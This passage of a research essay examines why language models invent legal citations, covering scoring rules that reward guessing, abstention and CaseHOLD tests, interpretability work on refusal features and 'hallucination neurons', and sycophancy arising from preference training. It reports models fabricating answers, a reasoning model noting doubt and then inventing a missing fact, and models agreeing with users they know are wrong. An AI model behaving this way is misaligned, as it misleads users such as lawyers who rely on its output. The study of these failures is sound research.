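Suppose the model responds to a question twice, once with a falsehood and once with "I don't know". Under the binary rule, both responses score −1, so neither is above average and training favors neither. Under the three-way rule, "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. But if one of the responses is correct, "I don't know" can score below average, and the model learns to answer that kind of question.

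The table shows what happened to the Llama model, averaged over four sets of questions that it had to answer from memory.

| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary rule | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way rule | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the three-way rule, the model gave less than half as many wrong answers as before and almost as many correct ones. We would expect this if scoring, as well as ignorance, leads models to guess. A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if it is larger than the penalty for abstaining. The binary rule took away one point for either, so it did not discourage guessing.

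Wei and colleagues also varied the score for "I don't know", this time giving the model retrieved documents to work from. A correct answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining scores −0.5, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 25 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if abstaining scores 0, and to 75 percent if it scores +0.5. As the score for abstaining rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 percent. Correct answers also fell, from 57.7 to 56.6 to 50.5 percent, so at +0.5 the model withheld some correct answers that it could have given.

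One result suggests scoring is only part of the problem. Wei and colleagues also trained the Llama model to copy correct answers, without scoring its output. On questions answered from memory, its wrong answers rose from 53.1 to 75.2 percent and its correct answers fell to 24.8 percent. They think copying answers it does not know teaches a model to write things beyond its knowledge. If so, a developer could abandon binary grading and still teach a model to guess by training it on example conversations in which the assistant always answers.

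Post-training can also make a model more likely to abstain from answering at one stage and less likely at another. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions in *AbstentionBench* that a model should not answer outright, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. They put these questions to successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. For most kinds of question, the model abstained more often after learning from example conversations, and still more often after preference training. It abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded it for answers to math problems and other tasks that a program could check.

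This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, since the stage that did harm was the one that rewarded correct answers. It also counts against the idea that preference training teaches models to bluff because raters like confident answers. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and other developers' raters may prefer different answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tested reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Two such models abstained 24 percent less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after making up the missing fact. *AbstentionBench* suggests that rewards for definite answers cause this. The link is indirect for these two models, because their developers trained them to imitate reasoning written by other models. Both date from early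 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

None of these experiments trained a model on case law, where answers need more categories than correct, wrong and "I don't know". A model can misrepresent a real decision, or get the main point right and add an invented detail. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) sorts legal answers into fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. A language model judges the answers. It may use only the legal material that the answering model saw, and is instructed not to count a shared topic as support. A scoring rule built on such labels could discourage models from misrepresenting real authorities as well as from inventing citations.

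### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Retraining a model is expensive, and a lawyer who uses a commercial chatbot can't do it. Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer would be much easier. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* with six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models took multiple-choice tests in medicine, general knowledge and graduate-level science, with the scoring rule in the prompt.

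In the harshest of the main settings, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so a model should have answered only if its answer was more than 89 percent likely to be correct. On the science questions, models that were not told the scoring rule averaged −3.66 points per question. Models that were told it averaged −3.47, although they could have scored zero by refusing every question. In another setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time.

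The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues offered them a gamble with the same stakes but no science question, they turned it down 93 to 99 percent of the time. They seem to have had trouble combining three tasks: answering the question, judging their confidence and deciding whether to answer. When Wu and colleagues gave them each task in a separate prompt, the average score in the harshest setting rose to −1.31, a large improvement but still worse than refusing everything. A single prompt that listed the same three steps in order helped much less.

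These results are a problem for confidence targets, at least as a quick fix. A target in the prompt makes caution the best strategy, but a model that has not learned to use its own confidence may not follow it. Kalai and colleagues want targets mainly to give developers a reason to train this skill, and Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that such training can work. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that their general instruction describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without many more needless refusals, though they doubt that it cures the underlying problem.

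### When the right authority is missing

In legal research, the right answer is often that nothing fits. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could give that answer. They described imaginary trade secret disputes using standard factors, such as whether the owner had taken security measures or disclosed the secret in public. Each model received a current dispute and two precedents, and had to argue first for the plaintiff, then for the defendant, then for the plaintiff again. The researchers instructed it to write a set phrase and stop if the current dispute shared no factors with the precedents.

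Thirty sets of cases had no common factors, so each model should have stopped every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30, Alibaba's QwQ-32B in 17, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 15, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek in 7. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stopped once, and the other three models never did. In one instance, the DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if it found no common factors, then generated an argument that two factors were present in both cases.

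The sample is small and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues also counted a refusal as a failure if the model did not use the set phrase, although this was rare. In the bad arguments, most of the factors that the models mentioned really were in the cases, but the models used them to support a comparison that had no basis. A lawyer who checked only whether the facts were right could miss this, much as one who checks only whether a case exists can miss that it has been misrepresented.

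Demir ran a larger test in October 2026 using CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case and originally stated that case's holding in parentheses. CaseHOLD removes the holding and offers five candidates, one of which is correct. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, picked at random, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer.

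In one test item, a court cites *In re Bernal* in refusing to introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight. When the true holding was missing, all six generative models that Demir tested (ordinary language models that write their answers) chose a replacement holding about remedies that someone had failed to seek in time.

Demir also tested four decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious was Jev, from the company TypeSafe.

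| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of the items that had no correct one. Jev did so in 30 percent, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of the items that did have a correct holding. The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would do at full effort.

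A wrong pick isn't always a guess. The replacement holdings resemble the originals, and a model may mistake one for the right answer. In a trial on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When it picked a holding although none was correct, its stated confidence averaged 91 percent. If that figure reflects how the model weighs its options, a confidence target of 0.75 would have stopped few of these errors. The binary grading argument concerns models that answer when unsure, and it does not explain why a model would be so sure of a wrong answer.

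Some models abstain when they should answer. Before training on this task, the small open model Qwen3-8B abstained on 58 percent of the items that had a correct holding. Demir then trained it on the correct choices, including "none of these" where that was right. Its needless abstentions fell to 7 percent, but its wrong picks rose from 22 to 38 percent.

How cautious a tool should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A needless abstention makes a lawyer spend time looking something up, while a wrong citation may end up in a filing. If a wrong citation is *k* times as harmful, the tool should answer only when its confidence is above roughly *k*/(*k* + 1). This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a penalty of *k*. For *k* = 5, the threshold is 83 percent. Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research and tried 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

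One way to make a system more cautious is to require a second model to agree. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when the decision model pplx-decider chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but the share sent to a person for checking even though the correct holding was present rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

### How often current models guess

Like Kalai and colleagues, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models and the companies training them to attempt every question. The firm's own benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), penalizes wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The current version has 3,000, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

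Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60 percent. Another answers 20 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 56, for a rate of 24/80, or 30 percent. The second model has half the rate but gives twice as many wrong answers.

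Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its figures from late October were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The results page for the current version also lists Carbon at 4 percent, but at medium effort. A strong model therefore need not have a tendency to guess. A low rate does not require much knowledge either, since the tiny LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 percent.

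These rates cover all six fields, so they are not error rates for legal citations. They also can't be compared with a developer's own figures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent later that day, using a different measure.

AA-Omniscience also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79 percent correct answers, so it must get about 12 percent wrong. This means it gives a wrong answer to about 12 of every 21 questions it fails to get right, a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. It still leads because it gets so many questions right that a one-point penalty for each error is too small to cancel the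 advantage.

The firm has carried some of this over into its general ranking of models, as Kalai and colleagues recommended for mainstream tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the ranking score, and avoiding hallucinations, measured as one minus the hallucination rate, counts for another 5 percent. A model that knows half the answers and declines the rest gets 5 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations, for a total of 10. If it guesses the rest and gets 30 percent of them right, its accuracy rises to 65 percent, but its hallucination rate is now 100 percent, so it gets 6.5 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucinations. On these questions, at least, the model scores higher if it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Another test in the same ranking, a revised version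 of Humanity's Last Exam that counts for 10 percent, still grades answers only as right or wrong.

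## What happens inside the model when it invents an answer

Test scores show how often a model guesses, but not why it answers one question and declines another. Researchers have started to look for the reason in the network's calculations. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that even its own researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

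### Reading and changing a model's activity

A network contains many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, every time the network processes a token. Researchers record the activations while a model answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier also works on new questions, the activations contain information about errors, though the model may not use it.

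To test whether particular activations help cause a behavior, researchers run the model again and change those activations partway through. If the answers change as predicted, and changing randomly chosen neurons has no such effect, the activations probably do help cause the behavior.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a second network to re-express the model's activity as 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a single concept. When the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active. When the researchers turned these down and turned on features for California, the model answered Sacramento, so it had evidently worked out the state as an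 intermediate step. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

### A default refusal and what switches it off

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. The model wrote "pickleball" when it was continuing plain text that contained the name, but when a user asked the question in a conversation, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of him.

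A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Almost any conversation with a user activates these features, so declining seems to be the default. An unfamiliar name activates them further. When the name was Michael Jordan, features that mark a known name or a known answer suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers then turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they turned the same features down in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave vague replies such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit less well, since turning on the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The features are probably only part of the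 mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in open models, which anyone can download: two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They gave each feature a score:

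separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For unknown-name features, they reversed the subtraction. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. For example, "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name feature, and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name one.

Each feature corresponds to a direction *d* in the space of the model's internal states. To strengthen the feature, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of that direction to the current state *x*:

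*x*_new = *x* + α*d*

On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the smallest model decline almost every time. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and adding this direction also weakened the heads that normally fetch facts about a name. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but removing the unknown-name direction from the network reduced them a lot. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

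Ferrando and colleagues found these features with tools trained on the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces a familiarity signal and post-training connects it to refusal.

### How a familiar name could lead to an invented case

A model can recognize a person's name without knowing the answer to a question about that person. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other researchers. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer.

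Several known-name and known-answer features were active when the model was asked about Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. The researchers suggest that recognizing Karpathy's name switched off the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

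Something similar may have happened when Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases. His request concerned airlines, bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention, and these familiar topics could have suppressed a refusal. ChatGPT would then have begun a sentence that needed a case name. It named a real airline, China Southern, as one of the parties, and that familiar name could have kept the refusal suppressed while ChatGPT filled in the volume, page and year from learned patterns.

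This is an inference, because neither team tested court cases, and outsiders cannot record activations in ChatGPT. Varghese is also not a famous name, so the familiar parts of the request would have had to outweigh it. Researchers could test the idea by asking an open model about invented cases, some with a famous company as a party and others with two unknown parties. If the idea is right, the model should make up more details about the cases with a famous company.

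### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons. They selected the neurons in four steps:

1. They asked a model each of many trivia questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, without ever declining.
2. They used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that contained the answer itself.
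3. For each neuron, they divided the size of its contribution to its layer's output by the size of the whole output. They averaged this ratio over the answer words and, separately, over the remaining words.
4. They trained a classifier to separate the answer words of wrong responses from everything else.

The classifier gives each neuron *j* a weight θ_j. Training minimizes

prediction loss + λ × Σ|θ_j|

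The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so the classifier keeps only the neurons that help most, and a larger λ leaves fewer. Gao and colleagues chose λ so that the classifier detected errors well and the model could still answer trivia questions with the selected neurons switched off. They called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, for hallucination.

These neurons made up between 0.001 and 0.035 percent of the total in each model. In Gemma-3-4B, that is about 35 out of 348,160. The table shows how often the classifier told right answers from wrong ones, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in parentheses. The trivia and biomedical sets were half right and half wrong, so a coin flip would score 50 percent.

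| Model (parameters) | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4 billion) | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Mistral-v0.3 (7 billion) | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 (24 billion) | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3 (27 billion) | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
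| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The last column is the closest to an invented court case because its questions are about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The classifier did well on these questions for most models, but for Llama-3.1 it did worse than one based on random neurons.

Gao and colleagues compared questions that a model knew the answer to with questions that it answered without knowing. They left out questions that it did not know the answer to and declined. The neurons might therefore indicate that the model lacks the fact, not that it is inclined to answer anyway.

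### Four tests of over-compliance

Gao and colleagues think the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, inventing an answer is one way of giving people what they ask for. If so, changing the neurons should also affect other kinds of compliance. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3, and measured how often the models complied in four tests:

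- **False premises.** The questions assumed something untrue, for example that cats have feathers. The model complied if it answered without correcting the mistake.
- **Misleading context.** The prompt included a passage with false information, in one example about Marie Curie. The model complied if it based its answer on the passage.
- **User pushback.** After the model answered, the researchers told it that they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. It complied if it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.
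- **Harmful requests.** The researchers put 390 forbidden questions into wording designed to get around safety training. The model complied if it gave harmful information.

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests, and faster in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. But some models complied less with false premises and harmful requests at intermediate factors, and Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first, then less often as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong scaling pushes a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

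That suspicion is also a reason to doubt the main result. The paper describes no comparison with scaling random neurons, so some of the extra compliance may come from general damage to the network, which could make a model lose both facts and safety training. The misleading-context test also counts behavior that can be desirable, since a legal research tool should usually follow the decision it has retrieved, even where its memory differs.

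To test whether the H-neurons arise in pretraining, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers fitted to the chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly picked wrong answer a higher score than a randomly picked right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. All six classifiers scored above 0.5 on all three question sets, and the two for Mistral models scored above 0.86 on trivia. In most of the models, post-training also changed the H-neurons less than it changed other neurons.

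This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins in pretraining. The word "compliance" fits less well, because a base model has no user to comply with. Pretraining could produce a tendency to continue a text with some answer, and post-training could then turn that into a tendency to satisfy requests.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies found that a classifier can detect many errors from a model's activations, but found little evidence that the selected neurons cause those errors. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection with Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of it. For the ordinary model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions. But of the 22 neurons they selected across three question sets, 19 had activations that closely tracked those of unselected neurons.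 Resampling the data changed some of the selected neurons each time, and no neuron was selected for all three kinds of question.

When Cavus and colleagues switched off the nine trivia neurons, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. If the neurons caused errors, accuracy should have risen. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, more than half as large a drop. In the medical model, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and switching off random neurons did not reproduce the fall. Cavus and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But their scoring counts a refusal as wrong, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model that had become more cautious would lose points for the correct answers it withheld and gain none for the errors it avoided.

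*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on medical questions. A classifier could predict errors from activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The classifier did not need specially selected neurons. For one model, its AUROC was 0.808 with the selected neurons and 0.807 with 500 random ones from the same layer. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, changing the selected neurons reduced errors no more reliably than changing random ones.

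*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) is the only one of these studies to include law. Vaddi and Vaddi used five small open models and CaseHOLD, the collection of holdings that Demir also used. On legal questions, classifiers trained on law had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.582 for those trained on trivia. The gap may be partly due to the format, since choosing among listed holdings is a different task from answering a trivia question. Picking the wrong holding is also different from inventing a case. When Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3, error rates changed by less than one percentage point.

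*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examines invented academic references, which resemble legal citations more closely. The researchers had nine open models write 108,000 computer science references from memory. The models were less accurate when asked for more references at once. One Qwen3 model got every part right in 6.8 percent of its references when asked for five, but in only 3.1 percent when asked for fifteen. Schwartz's repeated requests for more cases may have had a similar effect.

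They then trained separate classifiers to detect errors in the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). In Qwen2.5-32B, each classifier had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part of the reference it was trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other parts. So there seems to be no general signal for invention, even within one reference.

Switching off the neurons associated with wrong titles raised title accuracy from 76.3 to 82.8 percent, while multiplying their activations by four cut it to 4.7 percent. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than in the other replications, but it is still weak. Each condition covered about 100 references, so the improvement amounts to six or seven titles. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero, which looks like general damage to the model. Switching off the corresponding venue neurons lowered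 venue accuracy.

### Whether inventing cases and pleasing users share a cause

If H-neurons caused both hallucination and over-compliance, making a model less eager to please should also make it invent fewer cases. Gao and colleagues showed that the neurons predict wrong answers and that scaling them changes compliance, but not that scaling them changes how often a model gets ordinary factual questions wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi found almost no such change. The false-premise test comes closest to linking hallucination and over-compliance, since a model that describes a cat's feathers is inventing something to satisfy a request.

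Sycophancy may also have more than one internal cause:

- *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports separate internal representations for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user.
- Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text told them apart 57.8 percent of the time, but one that used internal activity did so perfectly.
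- *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. The two looked more alike inside Gemma-3-12B and more distinct inside Llama-3.1-8B.

Separate representations could still have a common origin, because one training reward could strengthen several mechanisms at once. But they make it less likely that a single small set of neurons produces both invented facts and every kind of sycophancy.

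The Batkin example shows that a model can invent an answer when there is no one to please. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "pickleball" when it was only continuing a piece of text, with no user to prefer one answer over another. A user's wishes may still influence whether a chatbot answers and which side its invented cases support.

### Not knowing and knowing but answering wrongly

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant fact or despite having it. More training data or more reliable refusals could help when the fact is missing, but would do little when the model has the fact and doesn't use it.

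Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often than usual, and the known-name features less often. This is the clearest evidence that these models have some internal signal that they lack a fact, although the Karpathy example suggests that the signal can fail when a name is familiar.

The best recent evidence that models can make errors despite having the relevant knowledge comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a study of twelve open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. When a model agrees with a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey identified the attention heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, and those whose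 output differed most between users with correct and incorrect beliefs. In the median model, 67 percent of the top heads were the same.

Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy in judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. The heads seem to help the model resist a user's error, and silencing them does not remove its knowledge. Meta's updated post-training for its 70-billion-parameter Llama model cut sycophancy tenfold, but most of the top heads for the two tasks still overlapped. This suggests that post-training can change how much the error signal affects the answer without creating or removing the signal.

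Silencing the heads was not a reliable test in the largest models. Pandey attributes this to other parts of the network doing the same job, and uses different interventions for those models. The signal may also partly reflect how unusual a statement is in ordinary text, since unusual statements are more often false. A model can also be wrong because it has learned something false or confused two similar facts, which involves neither ignorance nor a suppressed truth.

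A fabricated case such as *Varghese* has no true holding, so ChatGPT could not have known it. At most, it could have had a signal that the case was unfamiliar. When a model misrepresents a real case, it is harder to tell whether it knew the holding. A model that misstates a famous decision may have learned the holding and changed it to suit the user, while one that misstates an obscure ruling may be guessing. Researchers could distinguish the two by first asking the model a neutral question about the holding. If it answers correctly but then misstates the holding in a brief for one side, it had the knowledge and did not use it.

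## How the answer the user wants changes what the model says

Lawyers who ask a chatbot for help usually reveal which side they are on, and they often word the request as if supporting cases exist. Either signal could change the answer, and researchers call both effects sycophancy.

### Agreeing with a view and supplying what a request assumes

Suppose a lawyer writes to a chatbot, "I think a bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention. Find me a case holding that." Castel rejected that view in *Mata*. A model might also reject it if asked neutrally, but accept it here because the lawyer believes it. The model might then support the wrong conclusion by misstating a real decision about the treaty or by inventing one.

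The second sentence presupposes that a suitable case exists, and a model can supply a false one without accepting the lawyer's view. Suppose the lawyer had written, "I doubt that a bankruptcy pauses the limit, but my client wants a case holding that it does." A model that only agrees with its user would have a reason to answer that no such case exists, but one that supplies whatever a request presupposes would still produce a case.

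The request is reasonable, since lawyers are supposed to look for authority on their client's side. The problem is that the model does not admit there is none. This makes the second behavior hard to tell apart from the guessing that binary grading encourages. It counts as sycophancy only if the user's wish changes what the model does, for example if the model would have admitted finding nothing to a user who did not seem to mind that answer.

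### How preference training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that human raters like answers that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for preference training with a reward model.) They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The process then has three steps:

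1. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60 percent of the time.
2. In a standard reward model, the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first answer. Here it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favor of agreeing.
3. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

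If the model agreed with the false belief 30 percent of the time before training, it will agree 39 percent of the time when β is 1 and 76 percent of the time when β is 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. The calculation gives every agreeing answer the same reward, but real rewards vary. Training with a large β favors the highest-scoring answers, so a few very appealing wrong answers could increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

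The effect is weaker when a model almost never agrees with the false belief before training, because there is little agreement to amplify. Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without the reward model favoring it, because the reward model averages log-odds instead of counting wins. Suppose raters favor the agreeing answer 55 to 45 in nine comparisons, but favor the correction 95 to 5 in a tenth. The average log-odds is about −0.11, which favors correction.

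Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with the user higher than correcting them. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

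They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer where it scored correction higher. So optimizing for human preferences can make a model more or less likely to agree with users' errors, depending on the question. Across all the questions, though, a model agreed with users' errors more often after preference training than before.

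In theory, a developer can block the increase by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would be just enough. But the developer would need a program that reliably detects such agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

The best-known evidence that human raters favor answers matching the user's beliefs comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between pairs of answers. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. The model predicted 71.3 percent of choices correctly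 on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. With the other features held equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since studied the same collection and two others. The other two are Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by raters in five countries. The team had a language model score how strongly each answer agreed with the user.

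| Collection | Chosen answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was for agreeing with true claims, which is the right thing to do. Results for false claims differed between collections. When users made a false claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

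These figures are compatible with the 2023 result, because Sharma and colleagues held other features equal and the Meta team did not. But the figures make it harder to blame sycophancy on a general human taste for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on data full of correct claims may still learn that agreement earns a reward whether or not the user is right.

Removing flattering examples from the training data may not solve the problem either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a set of preference pairs that makes models more likely to give in to users. The chosen answers showed agreement in 5.93 percent of cases and the rejected ones in 6.41 percent. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one just 10.6 percent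 of the time. The model therefore can't simply have learned that raters reward agreement. The result depended on which two models had written the chosen and rejected answers, which suggests that a model can learn to give in to users from subtler differences between the answers.

### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

If preference training were the only source of sycophancy, base models would show none. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 versions of open models from five lines of development, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some of which began with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B".

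They measured how far ahead a model's own answer was before the suggestion, and how much of this lead the suggestion removed:

lead = ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the suggested answer)

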